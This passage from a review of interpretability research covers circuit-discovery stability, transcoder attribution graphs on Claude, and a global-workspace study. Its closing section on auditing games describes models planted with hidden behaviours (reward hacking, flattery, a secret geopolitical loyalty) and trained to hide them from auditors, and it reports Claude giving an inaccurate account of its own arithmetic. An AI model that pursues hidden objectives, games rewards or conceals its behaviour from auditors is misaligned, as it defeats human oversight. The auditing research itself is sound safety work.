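Differences in size also distort the study's most striking figure, a median overlap of 4% between circuits. Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 therefore has an overlap of only 0.1% with it. The sizes Mahale reports imply that the median overlap would still have been only about 5% if every smaller circuit had been part of every larger one. A better indication that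 the circuits differ is that only 1% of all pairs had an overlap above 80%, although about a fifth were equal in size and could have matched completely.

Random circuits had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for circuits of the same size that the search methods found. The methods therefore respond to something in the model, but they still disagree too often for an auditor to rely on a single analysis. Without the control for size, the random circuits appeared more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7% against 73.2%. This happened because any random circuit with at least 1,000 connections touches every head and MLP layer, so all such circuits produce the same claim.

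The surviving analyses are also an uneven sample. Nearly all the combinations that used comprehensiveness as the measure of quality survived, but 78% of those that used sufficiency did not, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses instead of the planned 25%. The study has a single author and covers one model and one task, although Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m.

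The flip rate also gives every combination equal weight, as if analysts were equally likely to choose each one. Some of the choices also change the question being answered. Miller and colleagues showed that two kinds of ablation can disagree about a connection and both be right, so part of the flip rate may reflect correct answers to different questions. An auditor who saw only the final claims would have no way to know this.

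### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues make the main argument for not worrying about such differences. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a copying task. Five random words followed by a sixth appear early in the text, and when the five appear again, the model should continue with the sixth. The task is the same whether the words are rare or common, so the team drew them from four frequency bands, plus a mixed condition. They searched for a circuit three times for each model in each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

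The circuits differed even when the search was repeated within one frequency band. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band had an average overlap of 38.5%, and circuits for different bands 36.6%. A researcher who saw a circuit for rare words and another for common words might conclude that the model copies them by different mechanisms. The team ran several tests of whether it does:

- They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found only for one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by an average of 73 on the others, so the extra connections are not specialised. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the original band.
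- They kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the full circuits had beyond the connections common to all five.
- They copied the residual stream from a text with words in one band into a text with words in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, as often as when both texts used the same band.

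The team call the pattern phantom specialisation. They think small differences in the data decide which of several redundant routes the search keeps.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. The team therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The same analysis found circuits for the two rules that overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control makes the negative result on copying much more convincing, although two rules that researchers built to be separate are easier to tell apart than two that a language model learned by itself. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement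 also found different circuits that worked about equally well across bands.

Each of the 75 circuits also outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of connections. This is a weak test because the team did not require the random connections to join up, so many of the random circuits probably had no useful path from input to output.

### What would reconcile the two studies

Mahale considered the possibility that the different circuits in GPT-2 small were interchangeable too, and rejected it. The two studies differ in so many ways that both could be right:

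| | GPT-2 small study | Pythia study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing between two names | Copying a word |
| What varied | Mostly the method of analysis | The words and the sample, with one main method |
| Circuit size | 10 to 10,000 connections | Chosen for each model to balance size and accuracy |
| Accuracy of the circuits | From 51% to 95%, depending on size | At least 80% of the model's own accuracy in the four larger models |
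| Main test of function | Whether two circuits get the same examples right | Whether circuits and activations work in other conditions |
| Conclusion | Not interchangeable | Interchangeable |

Mahale's conclusion depends on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of examples and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. They will agree on 82% of examples only because each is usually right, so their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. In GPT-2 small, pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but the kappa was only 0.015.

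Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger Pythia models agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. The circuits had average accuracies of 88 to 96%, so they would agree on about 79 to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The raw agreement is therefore no evidence that the circuits make the same mistakes. The case for a shared computation depends on the other tests, which are much stronger.

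A kappa near 0 doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either. Some of the circuits in GPT-2 small were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two names, and circuits that can't do the task wouldn't be expected to agree. Weak circuits can't fully explain the low kappa, because it stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%. But two good circuits could follow the same algorithm, leave out different minor parts and therefore fail on different sentences.

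The obvious next experiment is to take the accurate circuits from GPT-2 small, match them for size and run the Pythia study's tests on them. If the connections found only with one ablation method also help under another, the circuits are probably different samples of one mechanism. If they don't help, the choice of method is selecting different computations. Computing kappa for the Pythia circuits would show whether it can be low even when the other tests indicate a shared mechanism. The planned replication on Pythia-160m would make the two studies easier to compare, but it keeps the task of choosing between names, so it can't show whether copying is special.

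### How much of the variation is noise

Two analyses can also find different circuits because they used too little data or an inaccurate method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish this problem from a lack of identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. More examples or better methods could reduce noise, but they wouldn't help a researcher choose between two explanations that make the same predictions on every test.

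They began by patching single connections in GPT-2 small and measuring the exact effect on each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half the average effect, so a connection that matters for one sentence may matter much less for another. When they estimated the effects with a fast gradient-based approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

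Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to measure how much a circuit depends on which sentences happen to be in the dataset. A researcher with a dataset of, say, 1,000 sentences draws 1,000 from it at random, allowing repeats, searches for a circuit again, and does this 100 times. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 56%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 80% overlap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and recommend that every paper report its overlap.

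Changing the method had larger effects. On the greater-than task in a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, one method found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10. Each gave the same answer as the model on about 80% of inputs, but the two circuits shared only three connections. The results for choosing between names are less informative, because those circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. If a circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour, we can learn about the search method from its instability, but very little about whether the behaviour has a single mechanism.

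Wu and colleagues, in their study of variance in circuit discovery, show that some of the reported instability comes from the scoring method and that a better method can reduce it. EAP-IG moves in steps from a corrupted input to a clean one, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in a connection's activation. Suppose the activation rises by 9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0, and by 1 in the second, where the gradient is 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 10 by the average gradient of 1 and gives a score of 10. But the output changed by only 9×0 + 1×2 = 2, because most of the rise happened where it had no effect. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adds the results, which gives 2. In tests with separate samples of 1,000 examples, CEAP found circuits that overlapped at least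 as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, without losing faithfulness.

### Circuits inherit the dataset

A search method returns one circuit for the dataset it is given, even if the model handles different parts of that dataset in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by combining two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity-binding task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains. The researchers searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using each task alone and an equal mixture of the two.

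| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. It shared 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the entity binding circuit, but anyone who saw only its scores could have concluded that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a behaviour has one mechanism, because a mixture of two would score just as well.

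The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants, comparing 136 pairs across three models. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The one-way cases are ambiguous because a circuit for sentences with three names, for example, may contain the circuit for sentences with two. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

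These results suggest that the choice of task explains part of the disagreement between the studies of GPT-2 small and Pythia. Circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs when the task was completing a repeated sequence, which is close to the Pythia copying task, but in only 3 of 21 pairs when it was choosing between names. Copying may be unusually uniform. However, Mahale's flip rate barely fell when the wording was held constant, so differences between sentences can't explain most of that result.

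Wu and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement across different sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between the groups. Training models with mostly zero weights, as Gao and colleagues did, doesn't seem to solve the problem. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in those sparse models, but so did circuits for different tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase it in endless ways.

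That conclusion relies mostly on overlap, which is a poor guide to function. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 54% for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions and 55% for pairs that transferred in only one, so overlap couldn't distinguish the two groups. Even the pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 45%. A researcher who wants to claim that a model uses different mechanisms for two templates should therefore test each circuit on the other template.

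Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before the search by which connections seem to matter for each one. This separated the variants in all seven double failures, but in the other cases the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right because the groups are based on the same noisy scores that make circuits unstable.

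### Stating what a circuit claim assumes

Calling a result "the circuit" for a task assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way, that a new sample would give much the same circuit, and that no other circuit would do equally well on the tests. Lin and Liu propose that papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, which would make these explicit. Their audit suggests that papers rarely do so now, but it is small and provides only limited evidence.

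Mahale proposes a numerical way to test assumptions rather than only state them. The researcher runs the analysis with every setting that a competent analyst could defend and reports the share of runs that support the most common claim. Regulators could require a share of, say, 80%. The claims about GPT-2 small reached 41%, and even a version with only two possible claims reached just 73%.

This share measures agreement, and analyses can agree for bad reasons. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same claim, but random circuits of that size did too, so the agreement was no evidence about the model. A researcher could also raise the share by listing only settings that she expects to agree. She should publish the list before she runs the analyses, and report the share for random circuits of the same size alongside her own.

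## Explanations of large language models built from learned features

A circuit made of heads and connections shows where a model computes something, but not what information each connection carries. In a large model, polysemantic neurons make this difficult to work out. Many researchers therefore train a second network that replaces the model's neurons with parts that are easier to name. Anthropic has used such substitutes to explain individual answers by its Claude models. These explanations are easy to read, but they describe the original model only if it works the same way as the substitute.

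### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation *h* into a longer list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a sum:

*ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*

The columns of *D*, which are the features' directions, form the dictionary, and *b* is a constant. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a common training objective, which is to minimise the average of

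‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*Ω(*z*)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using many features, often the sum of their strengths, and *λ* sets its weight. Suppose the autoencoder can rebuild an activation from three features with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5, with a squared error of 0.2, or from the first two alone, with a squared error of 0.5. If *λ* is 0.4, the totals are 1.6 and 1.7, so three features are better. If *λ* is 1, the totals are 3.7 and 3.5, so two are better. The number of features an activation seems to contain therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chose. The objective doesn't reward features for being used by the model or for being easy for people to name, so researchers have to check for both separately.

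An autoencoder rewrites an activation but doesn't show how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer by turning the layer's input into a few active features and predicting the layer's output from them. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one.

### From a prompt to a traced circuit

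Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it works out "Texas" on the way or has simply memorised the answer. Their method has five steps:

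1. *Replace the MLPs.* The researchers run the prompt with transcoder features in place of the MLP neurons. The attention heads keep the attention weights they had in the original run.
2. *Keep the error.* The features don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so the researchers add the differences back in as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.
3. *Draw and prune the graph.* With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors. These contributions become the arrows of an attribution graph, and the researchers delete whatever contributes little to the output.
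4. *Group and name the features.* They read texts that activate each remaining feature and group similar ones by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".
5. *Intervene in the original model.* They suppress or activate a group of features in Claude itself and compare the results with the graph.

The graph contained a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both reasoning and a shortcut. Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When the "say a capital" features were suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

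In a more informative test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". There would be little reason to expect this answer if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The team's technique guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the model, because it fixes activations up to a chosen layer, and in those layers the direct effects on other features must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't redefine a group such as "Texas" to suit the results.

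Arora and colleagues repeated the case study in Llama 3.1 8B using ordinary neurons. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state, and altering these neurons could change the model's output. This makes it less likely that the two-step route is a product of the transcoder, although results from a different model can't confirm what happens in Claude.

### Planning a rhyme

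Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written the second line word by word and chosen a rhyme only at the end, as the researchers expected, or it could have chosen "rabbit" early and written a line to fit.

They traced the graph backwards from "rabbit" and found important features at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the word "rabbit" itself. The team then intervened in several ways:

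- They suppressed the features for the candidate words or the rhyme at the line break, or injected others, and the probabilities of the final word changed accordingly.
- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each position in turn. This affected the final word only at the line break.
- They suppressed "rabbit" and examined an earlier word, "like", which helps set up the comparison with a rabbit. The model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.
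- They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The third result is the best evidence against improvisation, because if the model chose a rhyme only at the end, the middle of the line should not change. Alternatively, the features might set only a topic, making a poem about rabbits likely to mention one. That would explain some changes in the middle of the line, but it gives less reason to expect the injected word at the end. However, one of the published successes ended in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

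The 70% measures how often researchers could impose an ending, not how often the model plans one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed the rest, or the model may not always plan. The injections also changed the task, because a line ending in "green" shows that the feature is powerful but doesn't rhyme with a first line ending in "light".

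Calling this behaviour "planning" adds an interpretation to the results. In a modest sense, planning means that the model represents a possible later word and that this representation affects the words before it. The experiments support this for the poems where the interventions worked. In a richer sense, planning means comparing several options and choosing the one that best serves a goal. The model represented both "rabbit" and "habit", and changing the strength of these representations changed the line, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as a sign of planning. But two candidates could also be active at once without any process that evaluates them.

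Later work tested for planning in this modest sense in other models. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Claude evidence as qualitative and proposes much simpler techniques for assessing implicit planning. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the future rhyme from activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But activation patching found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this signal. In that model, the rhyme depended on activations at the first line's rhyme word until around layer 30, and on activations at the line break after that.

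These results don't contradict the findings on Claude, but most of the models would have passed a probe-only test even though they didn't use what the probe found.

### How often the method gives an answer

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even these cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The team did not preregister its hypotheses.

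A known limitation of the graphs is that they treat attention weights as fixed, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. For example, when the model had to give the opposite of "small", an important step from "antonym" to "large" seemed to work by changing where heads attend, which the method couldn't show.

As with ablation and backup heads, missed mechanisms matter most when researchers find nothing. If a method detects a dangerous mechanism only a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm, a researcher who thought there was a 50% chance of such a mechanism should still think the chance is about 43% after finding nothing. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence against the model being dangerous.

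### The substitute and the original

Error nodes make the substitute model agree with the original on the prompt under study, so this agreement is not evidence that the two models work the same way. The errors also differ from prompt to prompt. If much of the signal passes through the error nodes, the readable part of the graph may leave out the step that matters.

Errors can also distort interventions. Suppose one number in an activation is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 8, and the researcher weakens a feature that contributes 3 of the 8. If she inserts the edited reconstruction, the number falls to 5, but 2 of this drop of 5 come from the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the error and changing only the feature:

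*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z*′ is the edited list of feature strengths. The number now falls to 7. This isolates the effect of the edit, although the new activation may still be one the model never produces in normal use.

A substitute can also compute the right output by a different method from the model's. For example, a rule that repeats the latest surname gives the right answer when a text contains only one surname. Lindsey and colleagues call such differences mechanistic unfaithfulness, and warn that a multi-step chain in a graph may not exist in the model.

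A similar problem arises when researchers simplify a network's representations. Friedman and colleagues found in 2023 that simplified versions of their transformers matched the originals well on familiar inputs but less well on new kinds of input. Before trusting a substitute, researchers therefore need to test it on texts that differ from its training data in the respects their explanation depends on.

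The features also depend on the dictionary. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary spreads one concept over several features. Claude's dictionary had a feature for law and government in Texas, which the team included in the "Texas" group even though the question about Dallas didn't involve law. In absorption, a specialised feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both apply. For example, a "Dallas" feature might carry the information that the city is in Texas while the "Texas" feature stays inactive. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model had skipped the middle step.

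Leask and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. This is more serious than features splitting into more detailed ones, because it means a small dictionary may leave out something the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features. One type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. The claim that a model has a feature for X therefore applies only to a particular dictionary until other dictionaries or methods support it.

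Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need a dictionary. Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons because these used the MLP layer's final output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, and with a better scoring method they were as small as circuits built from autoencoder features. They also have no error nodes, because neurons are parts of the original model. Polysemantic neurons are still hard to name, so these results support using neurons to locate a computation more than to describe it.

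### Names that carry human meaning

A feature's name affects what a reader infers from a circuit that includes it. A good score doesn't establish that the name is right, because names for features found in networks with random weights also score well. Researchers have more reason to trust a name if it predicts something that nobody had in mind when choosing it.

A feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers found it while studying sums such as 36 + 59. It was also active in an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model changed the year to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

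Names such as "planning" or "thinking" suggest many more abilities than a name like "adds 6 and 9". A reader may assume that something that plans can also revise its plan, pursue it over time or explain it, but each of these abilities would need its own evidence. Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 but did not accurately explain how. When asked, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but its graph showed one route that estimated the total and another that found the last digit.

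### A global workspace

In global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, many specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which many of these processes can read. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has representations with a similar role. They took no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

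They started from words the model might say. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) ÷ ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), with *t*′ at or after *t*

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by *J* and then by the unembedding to give a score for every token. Each token also has a direction at each layer, and the *J-space* consists of activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. Swapping two concepts means exchanging the amounts of their directions in an activation and leaving the rest of it unchanged.

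They tested five functions, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Function | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | The model thinks of a sport, and the team swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It reports rugby |
| Deliberate control | The model thinks about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appears in the lens |
| Internal reasoning | Asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, with "spider" swapped for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6; similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts |
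| Flexible use | The same swap of one country for another, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | Swaps of this kind worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity | "Spanish" swapped for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | It names the wrong language but still continues in Spanish |

Success on the reasoning test might show only that the direction for "ant" already contained some "6". The team checked this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which supports the view that the intermediate concept is a separate step in the reasoning.

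They also repeated the rhyme experiment with this lens. After a first line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so it affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. This supports the claim of planning in the modest sense with a method that doesn't use a transcoder. However, the experiment used a different Claude model.

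The last two of the five tests matter more than the first two in deciding whether the name "workspace" fits. The lens selects directions because they make the model more likely to say particular words, so it is unsurprising that changing them changes what the model says, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Deliberate control is also compatible with many simpler arrangements. In a workspace, different processes must read the same representation, that representation must have limited capacity, and much of the model's processing must bypass it.

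The results on flexible use are mixed. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, so the model may have processed them outside the J-space, or the lens may have had the wrong directions for them. Until researchers can tell these two explanations apart, a failed swap is only weak evidence against the theory.

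Selectivity has a similar weakness. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining a task as automatic if the model can do it without the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. They chose test cases where the distinction seemed clear, such as continuing a passage and naming its language, so those results are informative. But they have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

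The J-space carried meaningful content between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. It typically held around 25 active directions and accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations. MLP layers amplified its directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small set of attention heads also seemed to spread its contents between positions. Ablating these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads caused no such drop. These results are consistent with the J-space being a shared store that many parts of the model can read.

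The paper doesn't claim that Claude has the full architecture that the theory describes. Claude has no clearly separate processors, and information passes forward through its layers instead of circulating in loops. The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and it may miss content in the early layers.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain's workspace relies on loops that keep information active, and the theory predicts dedicated neurons, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with other content. The J-space also seemed to hold far more than the three or four items of human working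 memory.

Dehaene and Naccache's main concern was ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. In response, Anthropic's researchers gave the model inputs that mixed two country names. Activity in early layers changed gradually with the mixture, while later layers switched sharply from one country to the other. In another test, the workspace had room for only about six unrelated words, so the 25 directions probably overlap in meaning. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to limited capacity, but say ignition has yet to be fully demonstrated.

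Anthropic wrote in its public summary that Claude without the J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which goes further than the paper. Ablating the J-space severely impaired performance on tasks such as multi-step recall and writing sonnets, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or finding the odd one out. The model also kept much more of its ability to solve maths problems when it could write out its steps. "Struggled with reasoning that it could not write down" would be closer to these results and give readers less reason to imagine a mind that had lost its higher faculties.

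Ablating the J-space made Claude describe its own processing in more mechanical language, and it had the same effect on Claude's description of a person opening a letter. Together, these results suggest that the ablation changed how Claude writes about experience in general, although the first result alone might suggest that it removed the source of Claude's feelings.

### Four claims about one feature

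Besides labels and mechanisms, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about prediction and control. Applied to the "rabbit" feature, their criteria for all four look like this:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: it represents rabbits | Selected texts that activate it | The label predicts its activation on new texts, including some that should leave it inactive | It also passes on close cases, such as texts about hares |
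| Prediction: it forecasts the end of the line | A correlation in the poems used to find it | It works on new poems and beats a relevant baseline | It works on other kinds of verse, after checks for misleading cues |
| Control: researchers can use it to set the ending | A few successful examples | It beats a baseline, with side effects measured | It beats equally well-chosen alternatives and keeps working |
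| Mechanism: the model uses it to choose the ending | It is active when the line ends in "rabbit" | Changing it has the predicted effect | Tests also rule out reconstruction error and other routes |

The random sample of 25 poems is better evidence of control than a few chosen examples, but the injected endings often broke the rhyme, a serious side effect in a couplet. The evidence for the mechanism is at least moderate, and the finding that only the line break mattered is a useful extra control. The rows need separate evidence because Ma and Rui's probes support a claim about prediction even in models where the claim about mechanism failed.

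## Evidence from prediction and practical use

The researchers who proposed most of the explanations described so far also designed the tests and interpreted the results. For a harder test, a researcher can use an explanation to predict what a model will do on new inputs, give her methods to investigators who don't know the answer, or apply the explanation to a practical task and see whether it beats a simpler method.

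### Why the order matters

Suppose a researcher tests a copying rule on four sentences, each with two possible answers. A false rule has a 50% chance of matching the model on each sentence, and a 1/16 chance of matching it on all four. If she chose the rule before the test, and a true rule would certainly match, then four matches are 16 times as likely if the rule is true as if it is false.

Now suppose she runs the four sentences first and then tries 30 rules to see if any of them fits. Even if all 30 are false, the chance that at least one fits is

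1 − (15/16)³⁰ ≈ 86%

assuming that the rules match or fail independently. She was likely to find a fitting rule whether or not the true one was on her list, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.2. The rule and the data could be the same in both cases. The evidence is weaker in the second case because the results helped her choose the rule.

An old experiment is as good a test as a new one if it had no influence on the explanation being tested.

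### Sentences designed to mislead a model

Wang and colleagues used their circuit for indirect object identification to predict a failure in GPT-2 small. On their account, the model finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other one, so repeating the correct name as well should confuse it. They wrote passages in which John and Mary go to a store, a middle sentence mentions Mary again, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone the model has to name. The correct answer is still "Mary". As a control, they replaced "Mary" with "John" in the middle sentence.

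| Passages | Average logit difference | Probability of the right name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the wrong name | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't confuse the model, which did slightly better with a third "John". The result is good evidence that the model relies on repetition. It is much weaker evidence for the 26 heads in the circuit, because somebody who had never looked inside the model could have guessed that it prefers whichever name appears less often, and that guess predicts all three rows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these passages without the circuit, given enough effort.

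The prediction also gave only the direction of the effect, not its size. If repetition were the model's only clue, the model should have had to guess, with an error rate near 50%, but it still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the passages. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that their original analysis didn't cover. A more demanding prediction would have specified how often the model would fail, or which heads would change their behaviour.

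### Searching for a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The auditors can't adjust their account to fit the behaviour, and their account can be checked against it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the model's hidden objective, which was a form of reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring).

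The auditing game shows that auditors can find a planted objective, but the number of successful teams doesn't show how much interpretability contributed compared with the teams' other tools. Researchers can't measure this by having the same people repeat the game with one tool removed, because those people would already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. This gave four models for each behaviour,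 56 in total.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. A language model then judged whether any were right. Allowing ten guesses raises the success rates, but every tool had the same advantage.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
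|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the model has to use for its own reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

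The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on models given the stricter training.

Sparse autoencoders helped in one case. In a model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With a list of active features, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that only prompted the model. In another case, the features concerned the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue because the model cheats on programming tests. The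 agent still asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

Steering towards honesty failed for a different reason. Models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. The steering would have passed a test that measured only whether it made models confess.

These results are evidence of how well the tools work for a particular agent, and a more capable one might have made better use of the list of features. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces in its activations, so interpretability tools could do worse on behaviours that arise without such training. The best prompting tool may also have had an advantage on models trained on documents, where its success rate was over 80%, possibly because a model asked to continue a raw text tends to produce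 something like the documents it learned from. None of the tools traced a circuit, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a full mechanistic explanation would help an auditor.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

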